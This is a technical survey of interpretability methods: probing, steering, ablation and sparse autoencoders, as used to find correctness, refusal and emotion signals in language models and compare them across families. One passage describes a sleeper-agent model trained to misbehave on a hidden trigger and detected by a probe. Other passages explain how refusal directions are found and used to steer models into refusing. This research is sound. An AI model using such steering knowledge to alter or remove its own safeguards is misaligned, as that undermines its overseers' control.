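# Internal signals for correctness, refusal, self-reference and emotion concepts in language models, and which of them hold across model families

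## What is an internal signal, and how is it read and tested?

A language model is a program that continues text. To produce its output, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, which anyone with the model's files can record, compare and change. An internal signal is a pattern in these values that correlates with something a person can name, such as the input being a false statement or the coming reply being a refusal. Searching for such patterns is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field.

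Four kinds of signal each have their own body of research. A correctness signal correlates with a statement being true or the model's own answer being right, a refusal signal with the model declining a request, and a self-reference signal with the model describing itself rather than something else. An emotion signal correlates with the concept of a particular emotion, such as fear or joy, in the text the model reads or writes. None of these measurements shows whether a model feels anything.

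### Tokens, layers and activations

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

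h(after layer ℓ) = h(before layer ℓ) + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Its value at one layer, for one token, is an activation.

A model with 30 layers produces 600 activations for a 20-token text, so a researcher has to choose which ones to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, mostly read the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, because earlier tests had suggested that information about the whole sentence gathers there. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes grouped mainly by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, averaged over all the tokens of a text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, scored every token and kept the highest score.

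It also matters whether a signal is read from a base model or a chat model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. A chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model, is a base model trained further on requests and suitable replies so that it answers as an assistant. Most questions about refusal concern chat models, because a base model may continue a dangerous request with more text like it. Barez and colleagues warn that the further training can rotate the directions that represent some concepts, so a direction found in a base model may fit its chat version poorly.

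### Two ways to find a direction

An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector d of length 1. The projection of an activation h onto d, written d·h, is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. It measures how far the point lies along the direction and is used as the strength of the signal.

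All this assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings. Single directions often predict a concept and change behaviour, but some concepts appear to lie along curved surfaces or across several interacting subspaces.

To find a direction, a researcher usually collects two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and records the activations. The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1:

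d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the average activation on texts with the concept, μ₋ the average on texts without it, and the double bars stand for length.

The alternative is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities p match the labels as closely as possible. The vector w, scaled to length 1, is also a direction.

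Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions in the same data. Difference of means uses only the centres of the two groups. Logistic regression uses every point, so it can separate the groups better when their centres are a poor guide to how they differ, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Marks and Tegmark warn that this flexibility can mislead. If the texts also vary in another feature, and its direction is not at a right angle to the concept's, logistic regression tilts away from that feature to separate the groups more cleanly. The resulting direction no longer matches the concept's, but it is better for sorting new texts from the same source. Marks and Tegmark also offer a version of difference of means with a similar correction, which divides out the spread within each group.

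### A worked example

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers each, and six invented texts, three happy and three sad.

| Text | Activation h | Score d·h |
|---|---|---|
| Happy 1 | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| Happy 2 | (5, 3) | 5.4 |
| Happy 3 | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| Sad 1 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Sad 2 | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Sad 3 | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The happy activations average (4, 4) and the sad ones (1, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The scores in the last column are calculated using d. For example, Happy 1 scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The happy texts average 5.6 and the sad texts 0.6, so the halfway point is 3.1. A new text with activation (3, 2) scores 1.8 + 1.6 = 3.4, just on the happy side of that point.

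Logistic regression, trained on these six points with no penalty on large weights, converges towards (0.45, 0.89), the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups. This direction is only about ten degrees from d, but difference of means would classify a text at (6, 0) as happy, while logistic regression would classify it as sad.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

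h → h + αd

With α = 2, the new text moves from (3, 2) to (4.2, 3.6), and its score rises from 3.4 to 5.4. The remaining layers then process the altered vector, and the researcher checks whether the output is more cheerful. Checking only for cheerfulness is a poor test, because a large α can also produce nonsense. Wu and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate steered text on whether it contained the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. They combined the ratings so that failure on any one lowered the total.

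Ablation removes the component along the direction:

h → h − (d·h)d

For the new text this gives (3, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, −0.72), which has a score of 0. Everything at a right angle to d stays the same. In this example, 0 is lower than the score of the average sad text, so removing the component is not the same as making the text neutral.

Researchers summarize such results with a few standard measures. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposites. The two directions found above have a cosine similarity of 0.98, though in real models it can be high for reasons unrelated to meaning, a problem known as anisotropy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0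 is perfect. It is 1.0 in this example. If Sad 3 had scored 5.2 instead of 1.2, it would have scored above one of the three happy texts, and the AUROC would have dropped to 8/9, about 0.89. Cohen's d (unrelated to the direction d) is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, which here is 5.0 / 0.72, or about 6.9.

These figures overstate how well the direction works, because it was tested on the same texts that were used to find it. Real studies hold some texts back for testing.

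### Sparse autoencoders

Difference of means and linear probes both require someone to decide in advance what to look for, a limitation that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts against probing in general. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins without labels. It is a small network that learns, from a great many activations, to expand each one into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original from the few that remain. Its training minimises

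‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the rebuilding error plus a charge, set by λ, on the total size of the entries in z. Each entry has its own direction in activation space, and researchers call it a feature. The label comes last: usually another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a description.

That description can be wrong. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts per test from published SAE labels for two chat models in Google's Gemma-2 family and generated new texts for each concept. Difference of means beat the SAEs at detecting the concepts and at steering with them. A bad label can lower an SAE's score in such a test even if the feature itself is useful, but anyone who relies on the label has the same problem.

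### Readable, used, rightly labelled

A high AUROC for a direction is evidence that the signal can be read from the model's activations. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model uses the signal, and more again to show that the signal represents the concept it is labeled with.

Good scores on fresh texts, together with control tests for shortcuts in the data, support the claim that a signal is readable. Sometimes that is enough, as when the signal is only used as an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to behave badly only when the prompt contains a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the difference of means between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question whether the model was doing something dangerous. Projection onto that direction identified the triggered cases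 with an AUROC above 99%, so it worked as an alarm. But they attributed this success to triggered and untriggered activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them. It is therefore unclear whether the direction had much to do with danger.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information a probe finds. A model can carry information that no later layer uses, and Belinkov describes probes that recovered a property from models whose training task did not require it. Researchers can test for use by intervening on the signal, but interventions sometimes have no effect. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe learnt to recognise cases in which an error carried through a model's written reasoning. Steering 50 examples along the probe's direction had no noticeable effect, and neither did steering along four random directions. *On Reasoning Correctness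 Directions* (2026) reports that even when a probe for correctness finds a direction that takes part in the model's later reasoning, a different direction may steer better. So neither failed steering nor a failed ablation proves that the information is unused. Barez and colleagues note that after an ablation, the model may still hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another route.

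Klein argues that a probe's accuracy cannot establish that its label is right. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 when it does not, and let N be the same for the food. The score T + 0.5N is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every other review. T and T + 0.5N therefore both rank the reviews perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, although the second score is partly about food. Klein found the same problem in real probes for service, trained using the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on reviews in which the opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Among probes as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score between 54% and 83% of the way to the opposite class.

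*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested all three claims on a single direction and found that not all of them held. The models walked through a maze described in text, where an unavoidable wind carried the walker onto a tile worth plus or minus 15 points. The difference of means between good and bad outcomes gave a direction that could reasonably be called valence, the pleasantness of a state. In Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, this direction was only moderately readable, with an AUROC of 0.67 when the model had no warning of the wind and 0.83 when it did. Pushing the model along the direction changed 3.8% of its moves, while pushing it along any of eight other directions at right angles to the first changed at most 1%.

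Ablating the direction at one layer, however, only reduced the measured difference in behaviour between good and bad warnings from 0.313 to 0.303. Without ablation, a warning of a bad outcome changed about 41% of the moves before the wind struck, and a warning of a good one about 24%. The direction's label was also poorly supported. If the direction stood simply for how good the outcome was, its accuracy should not depend on how the model learnt of the outcome. But a direction fitted on runs with a warning kept only 24% of its above-chance accuracy on runs without one, even though the model received the same explicit score in both.

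After further training in the maze, with rewards for good moves, ablating the direction at three layers removed 19% of the difference in behaviour between good and bad warnings, up from 2%. The share of accuracy that carried over to runs without a warning rose only to 40%. The trained model depended more on the direction, but the direction still did not simply measure how good the outcome was.

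## What can make a signal look real when it is not?

A probe can reach high accuracy, and steering can change a model's output, for reasons unrelated to the concept a researcher has in mind. Known controls can rule out most of these reasons, often with little more work than training an extra probe. But each control addresses only one problem, so a signal that passes one can still fail another.

### The probe learns the task

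A probe is itself a small machine-learning model, so it can learn a task from its labelled examples that the language model never solved. If the activations distinguish one input from another, the probe can memorise each input's label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. Their probes read activations from ELMo, a language model of 2018, and assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they built a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might have label 12 in every sentence. Grammar is no help in finding that label. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its number, and so they define

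selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes tag about 97% of words correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. But the network with 1,000 hidden units memorised random labels almost as well as it learnt grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy reveals little about ELMo. Keeping a probe linear limits memorisation but doesn't prevent it, since even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right.

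Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

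Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that there is no difference between learning a task from activations and showing that the activations encode it. For them, the aim of probing is to estimate mutual information, the amount by which the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation R. The difference between them is the information the activation carries about the label. A probe's errors give only a lower bound on this information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however large the probe is.

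This argument has an awkward consequence, which Pimentel and colleagues draw themselves. A model computes its activations from the text, and processing cannot add information, so the activations contain no more information about the label than the sentence did. To get a meaningful comparison, they pass the activations through a control function c that throws part of the information away, for example everything except which word it is. They then measure the gain:

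G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

For parts of speech, the activations of BERT, another 2018 language model, gave a higher estimate than word identity alone in only five of eleven languages. So most of what a part-of-speech probe detects is available from a list of words.

The disagreement is partly about what probing is for. Pimentel and colleagues measure how much information is present, while selectivity roughly indicates how easily a probe can extract it, and they agree that ease of extraction needs a better definition. Ease matters for the signals in this report because a layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. A label that a linear probe can read is therefore at least in a form that later layers could use.

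A control task also has to fit the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded activations while two chat models reasoned step by step in writing. They copied each activation into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question at once. A minority of the copied activations led to the right answer. A linear probe predicted which ones would, with an average AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

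Activations from early in the reasoning work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by estimating position alone. To test for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. These scored 0.55, which leaves a selectivity of 0.28 that position cannot explain. The result was weak for one task in Qwen 2.5 7B, judging causes, where the real probe scored 0.52 and its selectivity was 0.04. They also put all the activations from a question in either the training data or the test data, never both. Neighbouring activations in a chain are so alike that, with a random split, the probe could have recognised questions from its training data.

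### The probe reads the prompt

A control with random labels doesn't detect a shortcut that correlates with the real labels. Suppose the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones. A probe can use length to predict truth, but not to predict random labels. The control score stays low and selectivity stays high, so the probe passes the test even though it detects only length.

The usual check for such a prompt confound is to train a text-only baseline, a classifier given only the input text, with the same labels and split as the probe. The baseline can be as simple as a logistic regression on length and word counts or as strong as a second language model. If word counts reach an AUROC of 0.86 and the probe reaches 0.88, the only evidence that the activations add anything is the 0.02 difference.

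The significance of a probe's lead over a text-only baseline depends on the baseline. If Pimentel and colleagues are right that activations contain no more information than the text, a powerful enough text classifier could always match the probe. A lead over word counts rules out simple differences in vocabulary as the explanation. A lead over a strong language model is more interesting, because a classifier that uses only the text has to estimate what the probed model has learned. A tie with a strong baseline does not show that the model lacks the signal, since the probe and the baseline may detect the same thing in different ways.

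A confound can match the property being tested exactly. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B, a chat model with 14 billion parameters, has distinct internal states for three kinds of reasoning. They took 250 questions of each kind from a different dataset: deductive questions from a logic test, inductive ones from a set of science questions, and abductive ones from a set in which the model picks the better explanation for two observations. A linear probe at layer 32 told the three kinds apart with 100% accuracy.

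Each kind of reasoning, however, came from its own dataset. A probe trained to name the dataset also scored 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels were the same. Sahoo and colleagues then used a linear regression to predict each activation from three features of format (the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response) and kept only what the regression could not predict:

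r = h − (the part of h predicted from format)

A probe trained on these remainders scored about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%.

The perfect score is therefore no evidence of separate reasoning modes, though the fall to chance is hardly evidence against them. Because source and mode coincide, subtracting whatever the source predicts also subtracts the average difference between the modes, whatever caused it. A linear probe has almost no ability to separate three groups with the same average, since the difference of means is zero and logistic regression does best with all its weights at zero. The score would have fallen to about 33% even if Qwen3-14B had three perfectly distinct modes.

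Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove real signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and length for future work. They also report a puzzling accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier given only the number of options. The abductive questions had two options and all the others had four, so this classifier should have reached 67% by getting every abductive question and half of the rest right.

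Regression can help separate format from label when the two partly overlap. When they overlap completely, separating them requires new data, such as questions of every kind in the same format, or several datasets of each kind with some held back for testing.

### The best layer is a lucky one

A researcher who tests every layer of a 40-layer model has 40 chances to find a signal, and more if they also try several token positions. The best result will look good by chance even if there is no signal.

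Take a probe whose scores are unrelated to the labels. Its AUROC on a test set will be 0.5 on average, with a typical error of

√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 50 of each, the error is 0.058. The highest of 40 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.16 typical errors above the middle, so the best of 40 such layers would have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.16 × 0.058 = 0.63.

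| Test examples per class | Typical error, one layer | Best of 10 layers | Best of 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.029 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

If 40 layers carry no signal and are independent, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Real layers are not independent, because each adds to the vector it received from the one before. Forty layers may behave more like ten independent ones, for which the chance is still 40%. This problem matters for an AUROC near 0.6 from a small test set, but it does not explain a score like the 100% of Sahoo and colleagues, who picked the best of 41 layers but tested on 750 questions.

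To avoid inflating a score by picking the best layer, researchers can choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. They can also shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search over layers many times, and compare the best score from the real labels with the best scores from the shuffled ones. Reporting every layer also helps. Mehrafarin and Konstas report results for all three layers they probed, and the layers they feature are within 0.003 AUROC of the best.

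Perfect scores create a different problem because they leave no clear best layer. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that several layers tied at 100% in small networks trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, so tiny accidents of training determined which one ranked best. In a four-layer Mamba, a type of network that updates a running state instead of using attention, it was layer 2 in some training runs and layer 3 in others. Ablating the probe's direction removed 12 to 14% of the network's above-chance accuracy at one of these layers and none at the other. Averaging the runs would have made a tie between layers look like a difference between networks. Jiang settles ties by taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the best.

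Selection can also enter through the labels that mark which activations led to the right answer. After their probing experiment, Mehrafarin and Konstas built a steering direction for each question by averaging the activations that had led to the right answer and subtracting half the average of those that had not. They then rotated the model's last activation before answering to point in that direction. Mean accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model reasoned in writing.

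But Mehrafarin and Konstas used each question's correct answer to build its direction. When the answer is "yes", the successful activations are those that made the model answer "yes", so their average may just push the model towards that word. A single direction for each task, averaged over all its questions, left accuracy at 46%. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that each question has its own task-solving direction. But the result would be the same if the directions carried the answers, because these differ between questions and would largely cancel out when averaged. They list the use of correct answers among their limitations, and their first attempt to predict a question's direction from the prompt alone did not raise accuracy.

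### Any push would do

A large enough steering push will change the output whichever way it points. To find out whether the direction matters, a researcher can repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length at the same layer. If k of N random directions do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B from one supposed reasoning mode towards another on questions it had got wrong. Steering along the chosen direction corrected 40.0% of them, but steering along 20 random directions corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the chosen one (p = 6/21 = 0.286). Adding two directions at once made the output incoherent every time, whether the pair was chosen or random.

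The test used at most 15 questions, which is too few to show much. It also used only 20 random directions, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048, and the chosen direction would have had to beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. The maze experiment by Li and colleagues used eight control directions, so its lowest possible p-value was 0.11.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer result. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped it in code-block marks. The researchers took the difference between the model's output vectors for an opening brace and for the code-block marks, and added it at layers 20 to 25. This removed the marks on every query and left the JSON valid. Neither 100 random directions of the same length nor ten directions built from unrelated pairs of words had any effect on the marks.

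Ablation needs a stricter comparison, with random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the chosen one. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/√5,000, or 1.4%, of its length. Removing so little seldom matters, so removing a chosen direction can do more damage merely because the activations vary more along it. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 that best matched the probe's direction in this respect. Removing any one of these reduced his networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 0.4% on average. Removing the probe's direction from a transformer trained on brackets reduced it by close to a third, so the damage was specific to that direction.

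The same measurement can show that an ablation wasn't a real test. Jiang further trained a larger, pretrained Mamba to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Its activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so ablating the probe's direction removed almost nothing and reduced performance by only 0.02%.

### The direction reads but does not steer

In the JSON experiment, one direction both separated the two kinds of output and switched between them. Galeone and colleagues compared this with a harder case, in which they asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real things. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about nonexistent things.

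Some of that perfect score probably came from the names themselves. Before any layer runs, the model looks up a starting vector for each token, and the length of this vector alone separated invented things from real ones with 83% accuracy. Galeone and colleagues reply that the activations also separated obscure real things from famous ones, which suggests that the signal reflects familiarity as well as odd spelling.

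The difference of means between the two groups also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less and make things up more. This is the study's best evidence that a direction can distinguish two groups very well and still be a poor way to control the model's behavior.

Galeone and colleagues also tried to measure the gap between detecting and acting as an angle between two directions. A language model ends with a matrix that has one row for each token, and moving the activation along a row makes that token more likely. They built a detection direction by subtracting the rows for confident opening words, such as "Paris", from the rows for cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". They built a refusal direction the same way, subtracting the rows for words such as "Yes" from the rows for words such as "cannot". The cosine similarity between the two directions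 was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. They treat this small positive value as a stable signature of the gap.

A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. "I" is on the promoted side of both, "The" is on the opposite side of both, and "It" is promoted in one list and opposed in the other. If all the rows had equal length and were at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine similarity of 0.11. Real rows do not meet these conditions, but a similarity that can come from the choice of words is weak evidence about how models work.

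The title's "failed control" is also too strong for this word-based detection direction. Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no false refusals on the 50 real questions. In a comparison on 20 questions about invented things, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the detection direction, 18 with that direction turned 15 degrees towards refusal, and 16 with the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction. Differences of one or two questions mean little. The 15-degree version later raised refusals from 13% to 60% on a separate set of subtler inventions, but that test compared it only with no steering, so it does not show that turning the direction helped.

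Galeone and colleagues reject the idea that the angle predicts whether steering will work, so a direction has to be tested by steering with it. For JSON, a difference of means taken from the activations was also nearly at right angles to the direction that steered well.

A probe that reads a signal well can still steer it poorly. One reason, which Marks and Tegmark warned of, is that logistic regression can tilt the probe away from the signal's own direction. Suppose the first number in an activation is s + n and the second is n, where s is the signal and n is unrelated noise. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly s. But a change in s moves only the first number, so steering along the probe's weights would shift the second number unnecessarily.

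Mehrafarin and Konstas found a large gap of this kind in real probes. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and the direction along which its two groups differed was about 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also changed more than that direction did when they retrained a probe on different questions. This favours difference of means for steering, but the gap cannot explain every steering failure, because the direction that backfired in Gemma was itself a difference of means. Galeone and colleagues suspect that the model's tendency to copy the name in the question overwhelms the signal. When they removed the component along their word-based detection direction, the predicted next token stayed the same.

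### Ablation leaves the information behind

Barez and colleagues warned that a model may still hold a second copy of the information after an ablation. Jiang shows that a single ablation usually leaves the information readable. This undermines both conclusions that researchers draw from ablating a probe's direction. If performance collapses, they conclude that the model needed the information, and if nothing changes, they conclude that the model wasn't using it.

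The experiments used small networks, most with four layers, trained on tasks with exact answers: whether a string has had an odd or even number of 1s so far, the result of a series of permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. Jiang ablated the probe's direction and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. On the bracket task, probe accuracy on a transformer's first layer was 1.000 both before and after ablation. For a Mamba on the odd-or-even task, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

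Ablating what a probe reads can be misleading when the model stores the same fact twice. Suppose the activation is h = (y, y) and the probe reads the first number. Ablation gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second number without loss. If the rest of the model uses the first number, performance collapses although the fact is still there, and if it uses the second, performance is unchanged although the model depends on the fact completely. Refitting the probe after ablation is a quick way to check for such a copy.

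To remove more of the information, Jiang used a method called iterative nullspace projection: train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what is left, and continue until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. The comparison was with removing the same number of random directions, and the measure was

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

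For the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, so the signals appeared unused. Removing the whole set of directions reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions. The contrast may be less stark than the main results suggest, because an appendix reports much larger losses from removing single directions in two of the same networks, 19% and 32% on the odd-or-even task. In one run of the tenth combination, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but the network still solved the task, as expected if the signal was readable but not needed.

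The method becomes harder to apply as models grow. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, Jiang removed up to 256 of 768 dimensions, and a newly trained probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Removing that many random directions lowered one model's performance on brackets by 42%, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of removing the chosen ones. The random sets had as many directions as the chosen sets, but they were not matched for how much the activations varied within them. Even when a linear probe falls to chance, a nonlinear probe might still be able to read the information.

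Ablating one direction can still show that the model was using it at a given layer, if performance drops much more than it does when matched random directions are ablated. The layer where ablation has the largest effect may differ from the layer where a probe is most accurate. In Pythia-160M, the bracket probe was most accurate at the last of 12 layers, but ablation lowered performance the most when applied four layers earlier.

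### A checklist

These questions apply to any study of an internal signal, though few studies will answer all of them.

1. Does the probe beat a control task aimed at whatever it could memorise in this dataset, such as a word, a question or a position?
2. Does it beat a text-only baseline, and how strong is that baseline?
3. Does any feature of format coincide completely with the label? If so, only new data can separate them.
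4. Did the researchers choose the layer, token position and steering strength on different examples from those they report, and without using the answers they are trying to predict?
5. Does steering beat random directions of the same length, and does ablation beat random directions along which the activations vary as much? How many did the researchers try?
6. Did they steer with the same direction that they read from, or with another one?
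7. After ablation, does a newly trained probe fail? If it still succeeds, the result says nothing about whether the model needs the information.

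## How can a signal in one model be looked for in another?

A researcher cannot copy a refusal direction directly from one model into another. Activations have 3,072 numbers in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and 4,096 in its Llama 3.1 8B, so the vector would not fit. Even if the lengths matched, the axes are arbitrary, because training starts from random weights and nothing pushes the 500th number in one model to mean the same as the 500th in another. Murphy and Brostow (2026) explain in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that one could rotate all of a model's activations, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same outputs. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* that matching emotion vectors in two models had a cosine similarity near zero, although the vectors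 corresponded once a map related the two spaces.

Four tests get around this problem. They run from weak to strong:

| Test | What the researcher does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | Finds a new direction in model B with the same labelled texts | Both models carry something that goes with the labels |
| Same distances | Compares which concepts lie close together in each model | Both models arrange the concepts alike |
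| Carried probe | Fits a map between the models and moves a probe from A to B through it | A's signal predicts where B's signal lies |
| Carried steering | Moves a direction through the map and steers B with it | The carried direction also changes B's behaviour |

### Repeating the recipe

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They then added each model's difference to its own activations on harmless requests, which made ten of the models refuse at least half of those requests. The exception was Mistral-7B, which refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with.

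If researchers reuse the same texts to look for a signal in each model, a prompt confound in those texts can improve a probe's results in every model family. A result that holds in ten models therefore needs the same controls as a result in one.

### Comparing distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares vectors only within the same model, so the two models' axes don't need to match. In each model, the researcher finds one vector per concept and computes the cosine similarity for every pair of concepts, then checks whether the pairs rank in the same order of similarity in both models.

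Here are invented cosines for four emotions, which make six pairs. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | Cosine in A | Cosine in B | Rank in A | Rank in B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy–calm | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fear–anger | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Joy–anger | −0.30 | −0.25 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Calm–fear | −0.40 | −0.20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Joy–fear | −0.50 | −0.15 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
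| Calm–anger | −0.70 | −0.30 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10. With n = 6 pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 10 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 60/210 = 0.71

A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Here, 0.71 is weak evidence of agreement because four of the 24 ways to assign the four emotion names to model B's vectors, including the correct one, give a correlation at least that high (p = 4/24, or 0.17). Swapping "fear" and "anger" in model B, for example, leaves the correlation at 0.71. In both models, the vectors group joy with calm and fear with anger, but they have little else in common.

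With only four concepts, even a perfect match between two models could not give a p-value below 1/24, so RSA needs more concepts. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used 21 emotions, or 210 pairs, in twelve models.

The texts can also cause the two models to agree. If the passages about fear and anger share many words, both models may place the two emotions close together for that reason alone. Running the same analysis on word counts would show how much of the pattern is already in the texts.

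RSA also depends on cosine similarities being informative, and in some models they are not, because all activations point in much the same direction. This tendency, called anisotropy, makes unrelated concepts look alike. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

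Subtracting the average usually helps, but Jeong did so and still had trouble with the base version of Google's Gemma-3 1B, whose anisotropy was 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. Its emotion distances correlated at about 0.20 with those of every other model, regardless of family. Rescaling its cosines to match another model's average and spread cannot fix this, because this rescaling does not change the correlation. Jeong recommends reporting each model's anisotropy beside the correlations, so that readers can treat an extreme case as a bad measurement and not as a model that organises emotions differently.

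### Which layers to compare

Models also have different numbers of layers. The usual solution is to match them by relative depth:

layer in B ≈ layer in A × (layers in B / layers in A)

Layer 14 of a 32-layer model then corresponds to layer 21 of a 48-layer one.

Comparing models at the same relative depth can be badly misleading for a particular signal. When Armstrong and colleagues added each model's own refusal direction at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its depth, the highest refusal rates on harmless requests were 100%, 100% and 6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0%, 0% and 100% in Qwen2.5-72B. Testing both models only at half depth would have wrongly suggested that the method fails in Qwen2.5-72B.

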